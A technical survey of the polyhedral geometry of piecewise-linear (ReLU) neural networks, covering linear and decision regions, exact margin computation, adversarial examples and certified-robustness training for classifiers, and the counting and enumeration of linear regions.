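# Decision regions of piecewise-linear neural networks: their geometry and its use in pruning and adversarial attacks

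## How a ReLU network divides its input space

A piecewise-linear neural network computes a continuous function with finitely many affine pieces, where an affine function is a linear function plus a constant. The most common examples use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, t). Such a network divides its input space into polytopes, which are sets defined by finitely many linear inequalities, and computes one affine function on each. If the network is a classifier, the border between two labels consists of flat pieces, which anyone who has the weights can in principle compute exactly. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023) survey the research that grew out of this fact in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*. They attribute this research to the field's return to simple activation functions, which let researchers apply linear and mixed-integer programming, long used in operations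 research, to trained networks.

### From weights to one affine map

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns one of K labels. A feedforward network computes the label in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, sums the products and adds a constant, its bias, to get its pre-activation. In the hidden layers, which are all the layers before the last, each neuron then applies the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is active when its pre-activation is above 0 and inactive otherwise. The last layer has no ReLU and produces K numbers, the class scores f1 to fK. The label is the class with the highest score.

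Take the ReLUs away and the network collapses. An affine map of an affine map is affine, so, as Huchette and colleagues point out, any stack of layers without nonlinear activations amounts to a single affine map. The ReLU prevents this collapse for the network as a whole, but not in the neighborhood of a typical input. The activation pattern of an input is the list of which neurons are active for it. As long as the pattern stays the same, every active neuron copies its pre-activation and every inactive neuron outputs 0, so each ReLU just multiplies by 1 or by 0. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, write this with a diagonal matrix D that has a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. With one hidden layer, weight matrices W1 and W2, and bias vectors b1 and b2,

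f(x) = W2 D (W1 x + b1) + b2 = (W2 D W1) x + (W2 D b1 + b2).

Both bracketed terms on the right are constant, so the network is a single affine map. Each further layer adds another D and another weight matrix, and the same argument applies.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example with two hidden layers and an input (x, y). The first layer has the pre-activations x, y and −y. If the first two neurons are active and the third is not, then x > 0 and y > 0, and the layer outputs x, y and 0. The pre-activations in the second layer are then −x + y, y and 0. If only the first two neurons in this layer are active, then y > x also holds. The output layer subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's, which gives (−x + y) − y = −x. So on the wedge y > x > 0, the network's six hidden neurons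 together compute −x. The same calculation gives the edges of the wedge, because under a given activation pattern every pre-activation is affine in the input, so every neuron contributes one linear inequality.

### Linear regions, decision regions and the decision boundary

A linear region is the set of all inputs that share one activation pattern. Each neuron contributes one linear inequality, so the region is a convex polytope, possibly unbounded. The line segment between any two of its points therefore stays inside it.

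Papers define "linear region" in different ways. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call a set of inputs that share an activation pattern an activation region. They use "linear region" for a connected piece of the input space that remains after removing every point where the function's gradient is discontinuous. Linear regions can be larger than activation regions, because two neighboring patterns sometimes give the same affine function, and they need not be convex. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in common use, no two of them equivalent, and traced small errors in earlier papers to the confusion. Defining regions by activation pattern is convenient for computation, since evaluating the network once at x gives the pattern there.

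A decision region is the set of inputs that receive the same label. Within one linear region the scores are affine, so the condition that class c scores at least as high as class s is a linear inequality. With K classes, K − 1 such inequalities define the part of the linear region with label c, which is also a polytope. The full decision region is the union of these parts over all linear regions, and a union of convex sets is often not convex.

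The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal. With two classes, it is the set where f1 − f2 = 0. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements*, similarly define the boundary for a network with a single output F as the set where F equals a threshold t, which separates the inputs with F below t from those with F above t.

### Flat cuts and bent cuts

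A neuron in the first hidden layer, with weights w and bias b, switches between active and inactive where the input x satisfies w·x + b = 0. These inputs form a hyperplane, which is flat and extends infinitely. It is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three.

A second-layer neuron switches on or off where an affine function of the first layer's outputs equals zero. Within each first-layer region, those outputs are affine in x, so the neuron's boundary is straight. The boundary bends where it crosses a first-layer hyperplane, because one of the neuron's inputs changes there between a sloping function and a constant zero. The pieces still meet because the function is continuous.

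*Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) contains an example small enough to trace by hand. Two first-layer neurons with pre-activations x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 cut the plane along its diagonals into four quarters. A single second-layer neuron adds a cut where its pre-activation, max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x1 + x2) − 1, is zero. In the right-hand quarter, both first-layer neurons are active, so the expression becomes 2x1 − 1 and the cut is the vertical segment from (1/2, −1/2) to (1/2, 1/2). In the bottom quarter, only the first neuron is active, and the cut continues from the segment's lower end as a ray down and to the left along x1 − x2 = 1. In the top quarter, only the second is active, and the cut continues from the upper end as a ray up and to the left along x1 + x2 = 1. In the left-hand quarter, the expression is −1 throughout, so there is no cut. The second-layer neuron therefore splits three of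 the four quarters in two, which makes seven regions.

Such a set is usually called a bent hyperplane. Hanin and Rolnick show that, for all weights outside a set of measure zero, it coincides with a single hyperplane inside each region of the earlier layers, so it can bend only where it meets an earlier neuron's cut. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, draw an example where three first-layer lines bend a second-layer neuron's cut into a closed ring of six segments. They add that a bent hyperplane, unlike an ordinary one, can intersect itself or consist of separate parts.

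For a measure-zero set of weights, a neuron's cut can fill a whole region of the input space. Grigsby and Lindsey give an example with first-layer neurons max(0, x) and max(0, y) and a second-layer neuron whose own line passes through the origin with negative slope, such as one with pre-activation max(0, x) + max(0, y). This pre-activation is exactly 0 wherever x and y are both at or below zero, so the cut fills a quarter of the plane. Random weights practically never do this, but the exact zeros and round numbers found in hand-built or pruned networks can.

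With two classes, the decision boundary is where f1 − f2 = 0. This difference is an affine function of the last hidden layer's outputs, just like the pre-activation of one more neuron. So, except in the degenerate cases, the boundary is a bent hyperplane like the cuts. It is flat inside each linear region and can bend only where a hidden neuron switches on or off.

### The three-neuron network

The smallest network that shows most of this has two inputs, three hidden neurons and two classes:

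h1 = max(0, x1), h2 = max(0, x2), h3 = max(0, −x1 − x2)

f1 = h1 + h2, f2 = h3

All its biases are zero. The hidden neurons switch along the lines x1 = 0, x2 = 0 and x1 + x2 = 0, which meet at the origin and cut the plane into six wedges. Clockwise from the upper right, they are:

| Active neurons | Region | f1 | f2 | f1 − f2 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1, h2 | x1 > 0, x2 > 0 | x1 + x2 | 0 | x1 + x2 | 1 |
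| h1 | x2 < 0, x1 + x2 > 0 | x1 | 0 | x1 | 1 |
| h1, h3 | x1 > 0, x1 + x2 < 0 | x1 | −x1 − x2 | 2x1 + x2 | 1 and 2 |
| h3 | x1 < 0, x2 < 0 | 0 | −x1 − x2 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| h2, h3 | x2 > 0, x1 + x2 < 0 | x2 | −x1 − x2 | x1 + 2x2 | 1 and 2 |
| h2 | x1 < 0, x1 + x2 > 0 | x2 | 0 | x2 | 1 |

Three neurons have eight conceivable patterns, and two are missing from the table. All three neurons cannot be active together, because x1 > 0 and x2 > 0 rule out x1 + x2 < 0. All three are inactive only at the origin, a single point. (The common meeting point is a product of the zero biases. A small change to any one bias makes the three lines enclose a triangle, which is a seventh region.)

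We find the decision boundary by setting f1 − f2 to zero in each row and keeping the solutions that lie in that row's region. Four rows have no such solutions. For example, x1 + x2 is positive everywhere in the first region and negative everywhere in the fourth. In the third row, 2x1 + x2 = 0 gives the ray from the origin along (1, −2), which lies in the region because 1 > 0 and 1 − 2 < 0. In the fifth row, x1 + 2x2 = 0 gives the ray from the origin along (−2, 1). The boundary consists of these two rays and the origin, where it bends.

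The cosine of the angle between the rays is (−2 − 2)/(√5 · √5) = −4/5, so the angle is about 143 degrees. Class 2 is the wedge between them that contains (−1, −1). It is convex because it is the set where 2x1 + x2 and x1 + 2x2 are both negative. Class 1 covers the other 217 degrees and is not convex. For example, the points (2, −3) and (−3, 2) both have scores f1 = 2 and f2 = 1, so they are in class 1, but their midpoint (−1/2, −1/2) has scores f1 = 0 and f2 = 1, so it is in class 2.

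In the first and fourth regions, f1 − f2 equals x1 + x2, although the scores themselves differ. The two regions touch only at the origin. Stargalla and colleagues compare definitions of a piece. If pieces must be closed connected sets, the two regions count as one and f1 − f2 has five pieces, but if pieces must be open connected sets, it has six.

### Which components are piecewise-linear

*Expressivity Saturation* (2026) defines an activation function of one variable as piecewise-linear if it is continuous and has finitely many breakpoints, with an affine function between consecutive breakpoints. The ReLU has one breakpoint, at 0. Sums, maxima and compositions of piecewise-linear functions are also piecewise-linear, but products and quotients need not be. These rules are enough to determine whether most components in use are piecewise-linear.

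| Component | What it computes | Piecewise-linear? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | t if t > 0, otherwise εt with a small fixed ε | Yes |
| Hard tanh | t, clipped to the range −1 to 1 | Yes |
| Maxout | the largest of several affine functions | Yes |
| Max or average pooling | the largest or the mean of a group of outputs | Yes |
| Convolution | an affine map that reuses its weights | Yes |
| Residual connection | the sum of a layer's output and an earlier output | Yes |
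| Squared ReLU | max(0, t)² | No, piecewise quadratic |
| GELU | t · Φ(t), with Φ the normal distribution function | No |
| SwiGLU | Swish(Wx) times Vx, entry by entry, with Swish(t) = t · sigmoid(t) | No |
| RMSNorm | a vector over its own length, times a constant | No |
| Softmax attention | a weighted average, with weights from exponentials of scores | No |

Many classifiers end in a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities. The softmax is not piecewise-linear, but it keeps the scores in the same order, so removing it does not change any predicted label.

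The "no" rows describe today's large language models. According to *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026), the original Transformer used ReLU, and BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 moved to GELU. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tried layers that multiply two branches computed from the input. Log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU, one of these layers. Shazeer had no explanation for the improvement. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted variant in modern language models, citing Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2. *Training nGPT* (2026) reports that the Nemotron-3 architecture uses squared ReLU, which is closely related to ReLU but is not piecewise linear.

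Switching the activation back to ReLU would not be enough to make a language model piecewise linear. Gemma 4 models, for example, apply RMSNorm before and after their layers (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026), and RMSNorm divides by the length of a vector (*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, 2026). Some components can approximate piecewise-linear ones. Swish behaves like ReLU when its parameter β is large, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) proves that softmax attention with a large enough scaling factor can approximate a network that takes hard maxima to any desired accuracy. But both results depend on values chosen for the purpose. Shazeer's SwiGLU layers use β = 1, and nothing guarantees that a trained language model is close to piecewise linear. The exact methods therefore apply to ReLU classifiers, convolutional networks and related models.

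### Pruning and adversarial examples

Pruning means removing weights or whole neurons from a trained network so that it takes less memory and computation. If this changes the network's scores, the decision boundary may move, and the inputs it crosses change label. Some score changes, such as doubling every score, leave the boundary in place. The effect of pruning on a classifier's labels therefore depends on how far the boundary moves and which inputs it crosses. In the three-neuron network, removing h3 makes the score f2 always 0, so class 2 can never win. The scores at the point (1, −3) change from 1 and 2 to 1 and 0, which moves it to class 1, and the whole quadrant where x1 and x2 are both negative becomes a tie.

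An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier's label changes. Croce and Hein treat the search for one as an optimization problem. Given an input x with label c, the task is to find the shortest change δ for which some other class scores at least as high as c at x + δ, while x + δ remains a legitimate input, such as an image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The shortest such δ ends on the decision boundary, so its length is the distance from x to the boundary. In the three-neuron network, take x = (2, −3), with scores 2 and 1. The change (−0.4, −0.2), of length about 0.45, leads to (1.6, −3.2), where both scores are 1.6, and any further step in that direction gives class 2. The boundary in this example has two pieces to check, but for ReLU networks in general the problem is NP-hard, and the number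 of linear regions the boundary might pass through can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

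## Computing the region and the margin around one input

Checking every linear region of a large network is infeasible, but the inequalities that define the region around a single input x are easy to write down. They sometimes give the exact distance from x to the decision boundary, and otherwise give a radius within which the label cannot change. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) derived both results in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* and based a training method on them.

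### From a forward pass to a list of inequalities

Let W(k) and b(k) be the weights and biases of layer k, in a network with L hidden layers and an output layer numbered L + 1. The procedure is:

1. Run x through the network and keep the pre-activation of every hidden neuron.
2. Record the activation pattern as one diagonal matrix of ones and zeros, D(k), for each hidden layer k.
3. Multiply the masked weight matrices. Start from V(1) = W(1) and a(1) = b(1), and for each later layer compute V(k) = W(k) D(k−1) V(k−1) and a(k) = W(k) D(k−1) a(k−1) + b(k). For every input z in the same region as x, the pre-activations of layer k are V(k) z + a(k). For k = L + 1 these are the class scores.
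4. Write one inequality per hidden neuron. If Vj is the neuron's row of V(k) and aj its entry of a(k), the inequality is Vj·z + aj ≥ 0 for a neuron that is active at x and Vj·z + aj ≤ 0 for an inactive one. Together these inequalities define the region Q(x).
5. Add the class inequalities. If x has label c, then (Vc − Vs)·z + ac − as ≥ 0 for every other class s, where V and a now come from the output layer. These cut Q(x) down to the part with label c.

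Limits on the inputs themselves, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, are also linear inequalities and can join the list.

At x = (2, −1) in the three-neuron network, the pre-activations are 2, −1 and −1, so only h1 is active. The rows of V(1) are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Masking the second and third neurons leaves output rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so f1 = x1 and f2 = 0 throughout the region. The neuron inequalities are x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≤ 0 and −x1 − x2 ≤ 0. The class inequality, x1 ≥ 0, is already one of these, so the whole region has label 1.

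### Two distances and a test

Each neuron's inequality has a hyperplane as its edge, and the ordinary distance from x to that hyperplane is the size of the pre-activation divided by the length of Vj. The smallest of these distances is the distance from x to the edge of its region:

d_B(x) = minimum over hidden neurons j of |Vj·x + aj| / ‖Vj‖.

The same formula applied to the class inequalities gives the distance to the nearest local decision hyperplane, which is where two scores would tie if the region's affine map held everywhere:

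d_D(x) = minimum over classes s ≠ c of (fc(x) − fs(x)) / ‖Vc − Vs‖.

If d_D is at most d_B, then d_D is exactly the distance from x to the decision boundary. Moving to the other side of any neuron's hyperplane takes a step longer than d_B, so the ball of radius d_B around x lies inside Q(x), where the affine map is correct. The nearest point on the nearest local decision hyperplane is in this ball, so the network gives class c and some other class equal scores there. No third class scores higher, because its hyperplane is at least as far from x. At every point closer to x than d_D, class c beats all the others, so the boundary cannot be any closer.

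If d_D is greater than d_B, the argument shows only that the label is constant within radius d_B. The region's inequalities give no information beyond that radius, so d_B is a lower bound on the margin, and possibly a very loose one.

At (2, −1), the distances to the three neurons' hyperplanes are 2, 1 and 1/√2, so d_B is about 0.707. The score difference is 2 and its slope is (1, 0), so d_D is 2. Because d_D is larger than d_B, this region alone does not determine the distance to the decision boundary. A search across neighboring regions would show that it is about 1.342. At (2, −3), the score difference is 1 and its slope is (2, 1), so d_D is 1/√5, or about 0.447, which is the length of the change in the earlier example. Here d_B is again about 0.707, which is larger than d_D, so d_D is the exact distance and no other region needs to be searched.

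When the test fails, d_D is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. It is too long at (2, −1) and too short at (2, 1). At (2, 1), d_B is 1 and d_D is 3/√2, or about 2.12. The nearest point on the local decision hyperplane is (0.5, −0.5), but its scores are 0.5 and 0, so it still has label 1. The nearest boundary point is the origin, at distance √5, or about 2.24. Croce and colleagues call d_D a good proxy in such cases, which is enough for a training penalty but not for a guarantee.

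### Other norms

People who study adversarial examples often measure a change by its largest coordinate (the infinity-norm) or by the sum of its coordinates' sizes (the 1-norm). The test and its proof still hold for these norms if the denominators use the dual norm, which for a p-norm is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. A change δ that takes x onto the hyperplane w·z + b = 0 must satisfy w·δ = −(w·x + b). Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖q ‖δ‖p, then implies that ‖δ‖p is at least |w·x + b| / ‖w‖q, and some δ always achieves this minimum.

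| Norm of the change | Divide by | Shortest change | d_B at (2, −1) | d_D at (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | the largest entry of w, in size | moves one coordinate, where w is largest | 1 | 2 |
| 2-norm | the Euclidean length of w | moves straight along w | 0.707 | 2 |
| Infinity-norm | the sum of the sizes of w's entries | moves every coordinate with a nonzero weight equally far | 0.5 | 2 |

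For images, the nearest point on a hyperplane may have pixel values below 0 or above 1. The nearest valid image on the hyperplane is then farther away. Its distance has no closed formula, but it can be found by solving a convex problem in one variable. Croce and colleagues first sort the hyperplanes by their distances without the pixel limits, which are never greater than the distances with them. They then solve the convex problem for each hyperplane in that order and stop once the smallest distance found is below the next hyperplane's distance without the limits. Including the pixel limits raised their lower bounds by 20% on average.

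### What goes wrong in practice

Many of the inequalities are redundant: dropping them leaves the region unchanged. At (2, −1), for example, x1 ≥ 0 already follows from the other two. *ReLU Neural Networks, Polyhedral Decompositions, and Persistent Homology* (2023) gives the usual test, which solves a linear program for each inequality. With the inequality written as "expression ≤ limit", the program maximizes the expression subject to the other inequalities. The inequality is redundant if the maximum does not exceed the limit. Gaines and Bi keep the tested inequality in the program but loosen it slightly to reduce rounding errors. They also prove that, for all weights outside a set of measure zero, regions have on average at most 2d faces, where d is the number of inputs, however wide or deep the network is. In their experiments, regions that contained training data tended to have more faces.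 Finding all the faces is slow in high dimensions, so *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (2023) suggests probabilistic methods that find as many as possible.

Computing d_B does not require identifying redundant inequalities. If one hyperplane is closer to x than all the others, the shortest step just past it violates only its inequality, so that inequality cannot be redundant. Redundancy matters when moving to a neighboring region by switching one neuron in the pattern. For example, switching h1 off at (2, −1) would leave no neuron active, and only the origin has that pattern.

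An input can also lie exactly on an edge, with some pre-activation equal to 0. Two or more patterns then fit it, and d_B is 0 whichever one we choose, as Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) note in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*. Croce and Hein dismiss the case because such inputs have measure zero, but it can occur in real images, where a blank patch of zeros gives a convolutional neuron without a bias a pre-activation of exactly 0. Code should therefore fix a convention for zero and apply it to every layer. The formula for d_B also divides by zero when a row Vj is entirely zero, for instance because all the neurons feeding neuron j are inactive. That neuron's pre-activation is constant throughout the region, so the minimum should exclude it.

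Most other layers are easy to include. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, write convolutions, skip connections, average pooling and batch normalization (with its constants frozen after training) as fixed matrices. These layers change V and a but add no inequalities. Max-pooling adds inequalities because its matrix picks out the largest entry of each group and is valid only while that entry stays the largest. A group of four therefore adds three inequalities. Lee and colleagues recommend average pooling or convolutions with large strides instead, since these avoid the added inequalities and usually perform about as well.

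The worst problem is the size of V, which takes N × d numbers to store for all N hidden neurons. The largest network that Croce, Rauber and Hein attacked had over 2.8 million neurons. With the 3,072 inputs of a small color image, its V would have about 8.6 billion entries, or 34 gigabytes at four bytes each. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein describe computing V and a as a small overhead on a forward pass, but Croce, Rauber and Hein say it takes about d forward passes, which is more realistic for large inputs. Lee and colleagues compute V by freezing the activation pattern, then feeding in the zero vector and, for each input coordinate, a vector with a 1 in that coordinate and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting the outputs for the zero vector from the other outputs gives the columns of V. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, this made a training step about 12 times faster than using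 backpropagation to compute the same gradients.

Some algorithms need only the product of V with a vector, which one pass through the network computes. Croce, Rauber and Hein use this to run their attack on any network that fits in a graphics card's memory. This doesn't work for d_B, which requires the norm of every row of V. For the 2-norm, a program can add up the squared entries a few columns at a time, which saves memory but still takes d passes. For images of about 270,000 numbers, Lee and colleagues found that exact margins took too much computation without a cluster of graphics cards, so they measured how much gradients varied at sampled points instead.

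### Training for larger regions

In ordinary networks d_B is usually tiny. Lee and colleagues trained a four-layer network on MNIST and found that the 10,000 test images each lay in a different region, with a median d_B of 0.0006 in the 2-norm. Their training method, designed to produce stable gradients, raised the median to 0.0092 with no loss of accuracy.

Croce and colleagues wanted larger guarantees, so they added a penalty to the usual training loss for each training input:

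max(0, 1 − d_B/γB) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γD).

The distance d_D is computed for the true label and is negative if the network misclassifies the input. The penalty is zero once both distances exceed their targets, γB and γD. To speed up training, the first term was averaged over many nearby hyperplanes, whose number started at 10% of the number of hidden neurons and fell to 2%. The best targets were equal, and usually 1.5 to 2 times the radius to be certified.

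Their main measure was robust error, the share of test images that the network gets wrong after the worst change within a given radius. Attacks give a lower bound on it, and proofs give an upper bound. These are the results for small convolutional networks under the infinity-norm, on MNIST with radius 0.1 and on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, with radius 2/255:

| Training | MNIST test error | MNIST robust error | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-10 robust error |
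|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.91% | 74.0–100% | 24.63% | 91.0–100% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.82% | 3.0–100% | 27.04% | 52.5–88.5% |
| Wong and Kolter's robust loss | 1.26% | 4.4% | 38.91% | 46.6–48.0% |
| With the region penalty | 1.65% | 6.0% | 34.61% | 57.5–61.0% |
| Region penalty and adversarial examples | 1.19% | 3.6% | 35.38% | 47.9–54.2% |

Croce and colleagues computed the upper bounds in the table with Wong and Kolter's convex relaxation and a mixed-integer solver, which treats each neuron's state as a 0-or-1 variable, rather than from d_B. Their own single-region bound was weaker, averaging 0.22 on one MNIST network, compared with 0.69 from the relaxation. The penalty made networks easier for other methods to verify, because fewer neurons switch near the data. On an ordinary MNIST network, the solver took almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 images and certified 1% of them.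 On networks trained with the penalty, it took 35 to 79 minutes and certified at least 99.3%. Without the d_B term, the average certified distance for a one-hidden-layer MNIST network fell from 0.69 to 0.35.

The penalty also made the exact test succeed more often, but the gain varied widely. For one-hidden-layer networks with 1,024 neurons, the share of test images with d_D at most d_B rose from 1.12% to 99.97% on German traffic signs, from 0.37% to 11.22% on pictures of clothing, and from 0.02% to 0.20% on MNIST. For convolutional networks, this share never exceeded 0.09%. The traffic-sign result was still useful for checking attacks, and it showed that the widely used attack by Carlini and Wagner returned changes at least 10% longer than the true minimum for 2,330 of the 12,630 test images.

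Researchers have since moved on to other training methods. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) lists the region penalty among the earlier "geometric regularizers". Current methods combine the loss on an adversarial example, which underestimates the worst-case loss, with a loss from interval bound propagation, which overestimates it by passing lower and upper limits for every neuron through the network. After training, a branch-and-bound verifier proves robustness by splitting the problem on the states of individual neurons. De Palma adds distillation from an adversarially trained teacher network and reaches 81.59% ordinary accuracy and 64.43% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. Training with the region penalty and adversarial examples reaches 64.6% and 45.8% on the same measures, although part of the gap is due to De Palma's larger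 network.

Progress has been much slower at larger radii. At 8/255, De Palma certifies only 35.05% of images, and Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, find that older interval methods remain competitive there when properly tuned. They also warn that researchers in this field commonly tune settings on the test images. When Kaulen et al. tuned on held-out training images instead, every method did worse on CIFAR-10, so many published accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

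## Counting regions and mapping the decision boundary

To map the whole decision boundary, a program has to visit every linear region that the boundary passes through, so the amount of computation depends mainly on the number of regions. For a network with one hidden layer, a short formula gives the maximum number of regions.

### Regions made by one layer

Suppose the n neurons of the first hidden layer have hyperplanes in general position in d dimensions: any k of them, for k up to d, meet in a set of dimension d − k, and no more than d pass through one point. In the plane, this rules out parallel lines and three lines through one point. Let R(n, d) be the number of regions, and add the hyperplanes one at a time. The n − 1 earlier ones cut the newest into R(n − 1, d − 1) pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. Therefore

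R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1).

With no hyperplanes there is one region, and from there the recursion gives

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + ... + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i hyperplanes out of n. Gaines and Bi credit the formula to Buck (1943).

For three lines in the plane, the sum is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. The first line divides the plane into two regions, and the second brings the total to four. The third crosses the other two at two different points, which divide it into three pieces. Each piece splits one region in two, so the third line adds three regions. In the three-neuron network, the third line passes through the point where the first two meet, so it has only two pieces and adds two regions, for a total of six.

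If n is at most d, the sum is 2ⁿ, so every activation pattern occurs somewhere. A network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, which is tiny by current standards, therefore has 2¹⁰⁰ regions, or about 10³⁰. If d stays fixed while n grows, the number of regions grows roughly as nᵈ/d!.

### What depth adds

Inside each first-layer region, the second layer's neurons cut along hyperplanes, so n₂ neurons can split the region into at most R(n₂, d) parts. Multiplying these limits over all layers gives an upper bound on the number of regions in the whole network. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018) tightened this bound by tracking dimension. Where only k neurons of a layer are active, the layer's output varies in at most k dimensions, so n neurons in the next layer can split that region into at most R(n, k) parts.

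Suppose we add a second hidden layer of three neurons to the three-neuron network. Three of the six wedges have only one active first-layer neuron. In the wedge where only h1 is active, for example, every second-layer pre-activation depends on x1 alone, so the new cuts are parallel lines and make at most four parts. The other three wedges have two active neurons and can have up to seven parts each. The total is at most 3 × 4 + 3 × 7 = 33 regions, compared with 6 × 7 = 42 if every wedge could have seven parts.

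Deep networks can still have far more regions than shallow ones of the same size. For an input x between 0 and 1, the two-neuron function t(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. If its output is fed into a second copy, that copy rises and falls twice, which makes four pieces. With L copies there are 2ᴸ pieces, so ten layers with 20 neurons in total give 1,024 pieces, while a single layer of 20 neurons gives at most 21. Montúfar and colleagues (2014) applied the same idea to every input coordinate at once. In their construction for d inputs, each layer of width m, except the last, multiplies the number of regions by (m/d)ᵈ, with m/d rounded down.

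The construction needs carefully chosen weights, and its slopes double with every layer, unlike those of typical networks. Along a line through the input space, a neuron switches each time its pre-activation crosses zero, and a pre-activation that changes slowly cannot cross zero often. Hanin and Rolnick used this to bound the average number of regions in networks with random weights and biases. In a large enough cube, the average number per unit of volume is at most (Tn)ᵈ/d!, where n is the total number of neurons (at least d) and T depends on the slopes and on how widely the biases spread. If the slopes stay bounded, arranging the same neurons in more layers changes this bound little.

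Counts from trained networks agree well with this. Gaines and Bi trained small networks to separate three clusters of points and enumerated every region. The table shows their average region counts for networks with four inputs and hidden layers of 16 neurons. It also gives the number of regions that a single layer with the same total number of neurons would have, and the upper bound from simple multiplication.

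| Hidden layers | Regions found | Same neurons in one layer | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 2,517 |
| 2 | 42,243 | 41,449 | 6.3 million |
| 3 | about 223,000 | 213,053 | 16 billion |
| 4 | about 624,000 | 679,121 | 40 trillion |

The trained networks have about as many regions as a single layer would, a tiny fraction of the number their depth allows. But they were trained for only ten epochs on an easy task, and longer training or a harder task might move them further from their random initial weights.

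### Exact counting is hard

The formula settles the count for one layer only if the hyperplanes are in general position. With special weights, a program has to find out which hyperplanes meet in unexpected ways. Stargalla and colleagues prove that exact counting is then #P-hard under all six of their definitions of a region. This means that no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless a widely believed conjecture is false. It is easy, on the other hand, to decide whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one region. (The answer can be no even when neurons switch, if the definition looks only at the function: max(0, x) − max(0, −x) is just x.)

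With two or more hidden layers, even that question is NP-hard. Stargalla and colleagues also show that, under common assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the number of regions to within an exponential factor. Polynomial memory is enough to count regions under three of the definitions, although the running time may be exponential. These are worst-case results and don't rule out enumerating the regions of a small network.

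### Extracting the regions exactly

Enumerating regions and their faces and corners requires labels for all three. Masden (2025) uses sign sequences, which give each neuron a 1 if its pre-activation is positive, a −1 if it is negative and a 0 if it is zero. In d dimensions, a region's sequence has no zeros, a face's has one and a corner's has d. Masden proves that, outside a measure-zero set of weights, every region, face, edge and corner has its own sequence. Replacing the zeros in a corner's sequence with 1 or −1 in every possible way then gives the 2ᵈ regions around that corner. The three-neuron network is one of the exceptions. Its only corner, the origin, has the sequence (0, 0, 0), with three zeros instead of two, and two of the eight possible replacements match no region.

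Gaines and Bi enumerate regions with a breadth-first search:

1. Run any input through the network and record its sign sequence.
2. Solve one linear program per neuron to find which inequalities form faces of the region.
3. For each face, flip that neuron's sign to get the sequence of the neighboring region.
4. Put every new sequence in a queue, and repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

Berzins (2023) avoids linear programs by storing the regions' corners and edges. The method starts with a box and adds the neurons in layer order. Each new neuron's pre-activation is affine along every existing edge, so the neuron's cut crosses an edge if the pre-activations at the edge's two ends have opposite signs. Linear interpolation then gives the crossing point. New edges join the crossing points that lie on the same two-dimensional face.

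The same method extracts the decision boundary if f1 − f2 is treated as the last pre-activation. For the three-neuron network on the square with corners (±2, ±2), the three neurons' cuts produce nine corners: the four corners of the square, the midpoints of its sides and the origin. The score difference is 2 at (2, −2) and −2 at (0, −2), so the boundary crosses the edge between them at its midpoint, (1, −2). The difference is −2 at (−2, 0) and 2 at (−2, 2), which gives a second crossing at (−2, 1). It is zero at the origin and changes sign on no other edge. Joining the crossings to the origin gives the two rays found earlier. This method works well when the network has only a few inputs, but a box in d dimensions already has 2ᵈ corners before the first cut.

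For images, one can compute an exact map of a two-dimensional slice of the input space. The inputs on the slice have the form x = p + su + tv, where p is a point on the plane and u and v are directions in it. The first layer's pre-activations are then (W1 u)s + (W1 v)t + (W1 p + b1), so on the slice the network is a ReLU network with two inputs, s and t. SplineCam, a program by Humayun and colleagues (2023), computes the polygons and the decision boundary on such slices. However, the boundary point nearest to an image will usually lie off the slice.

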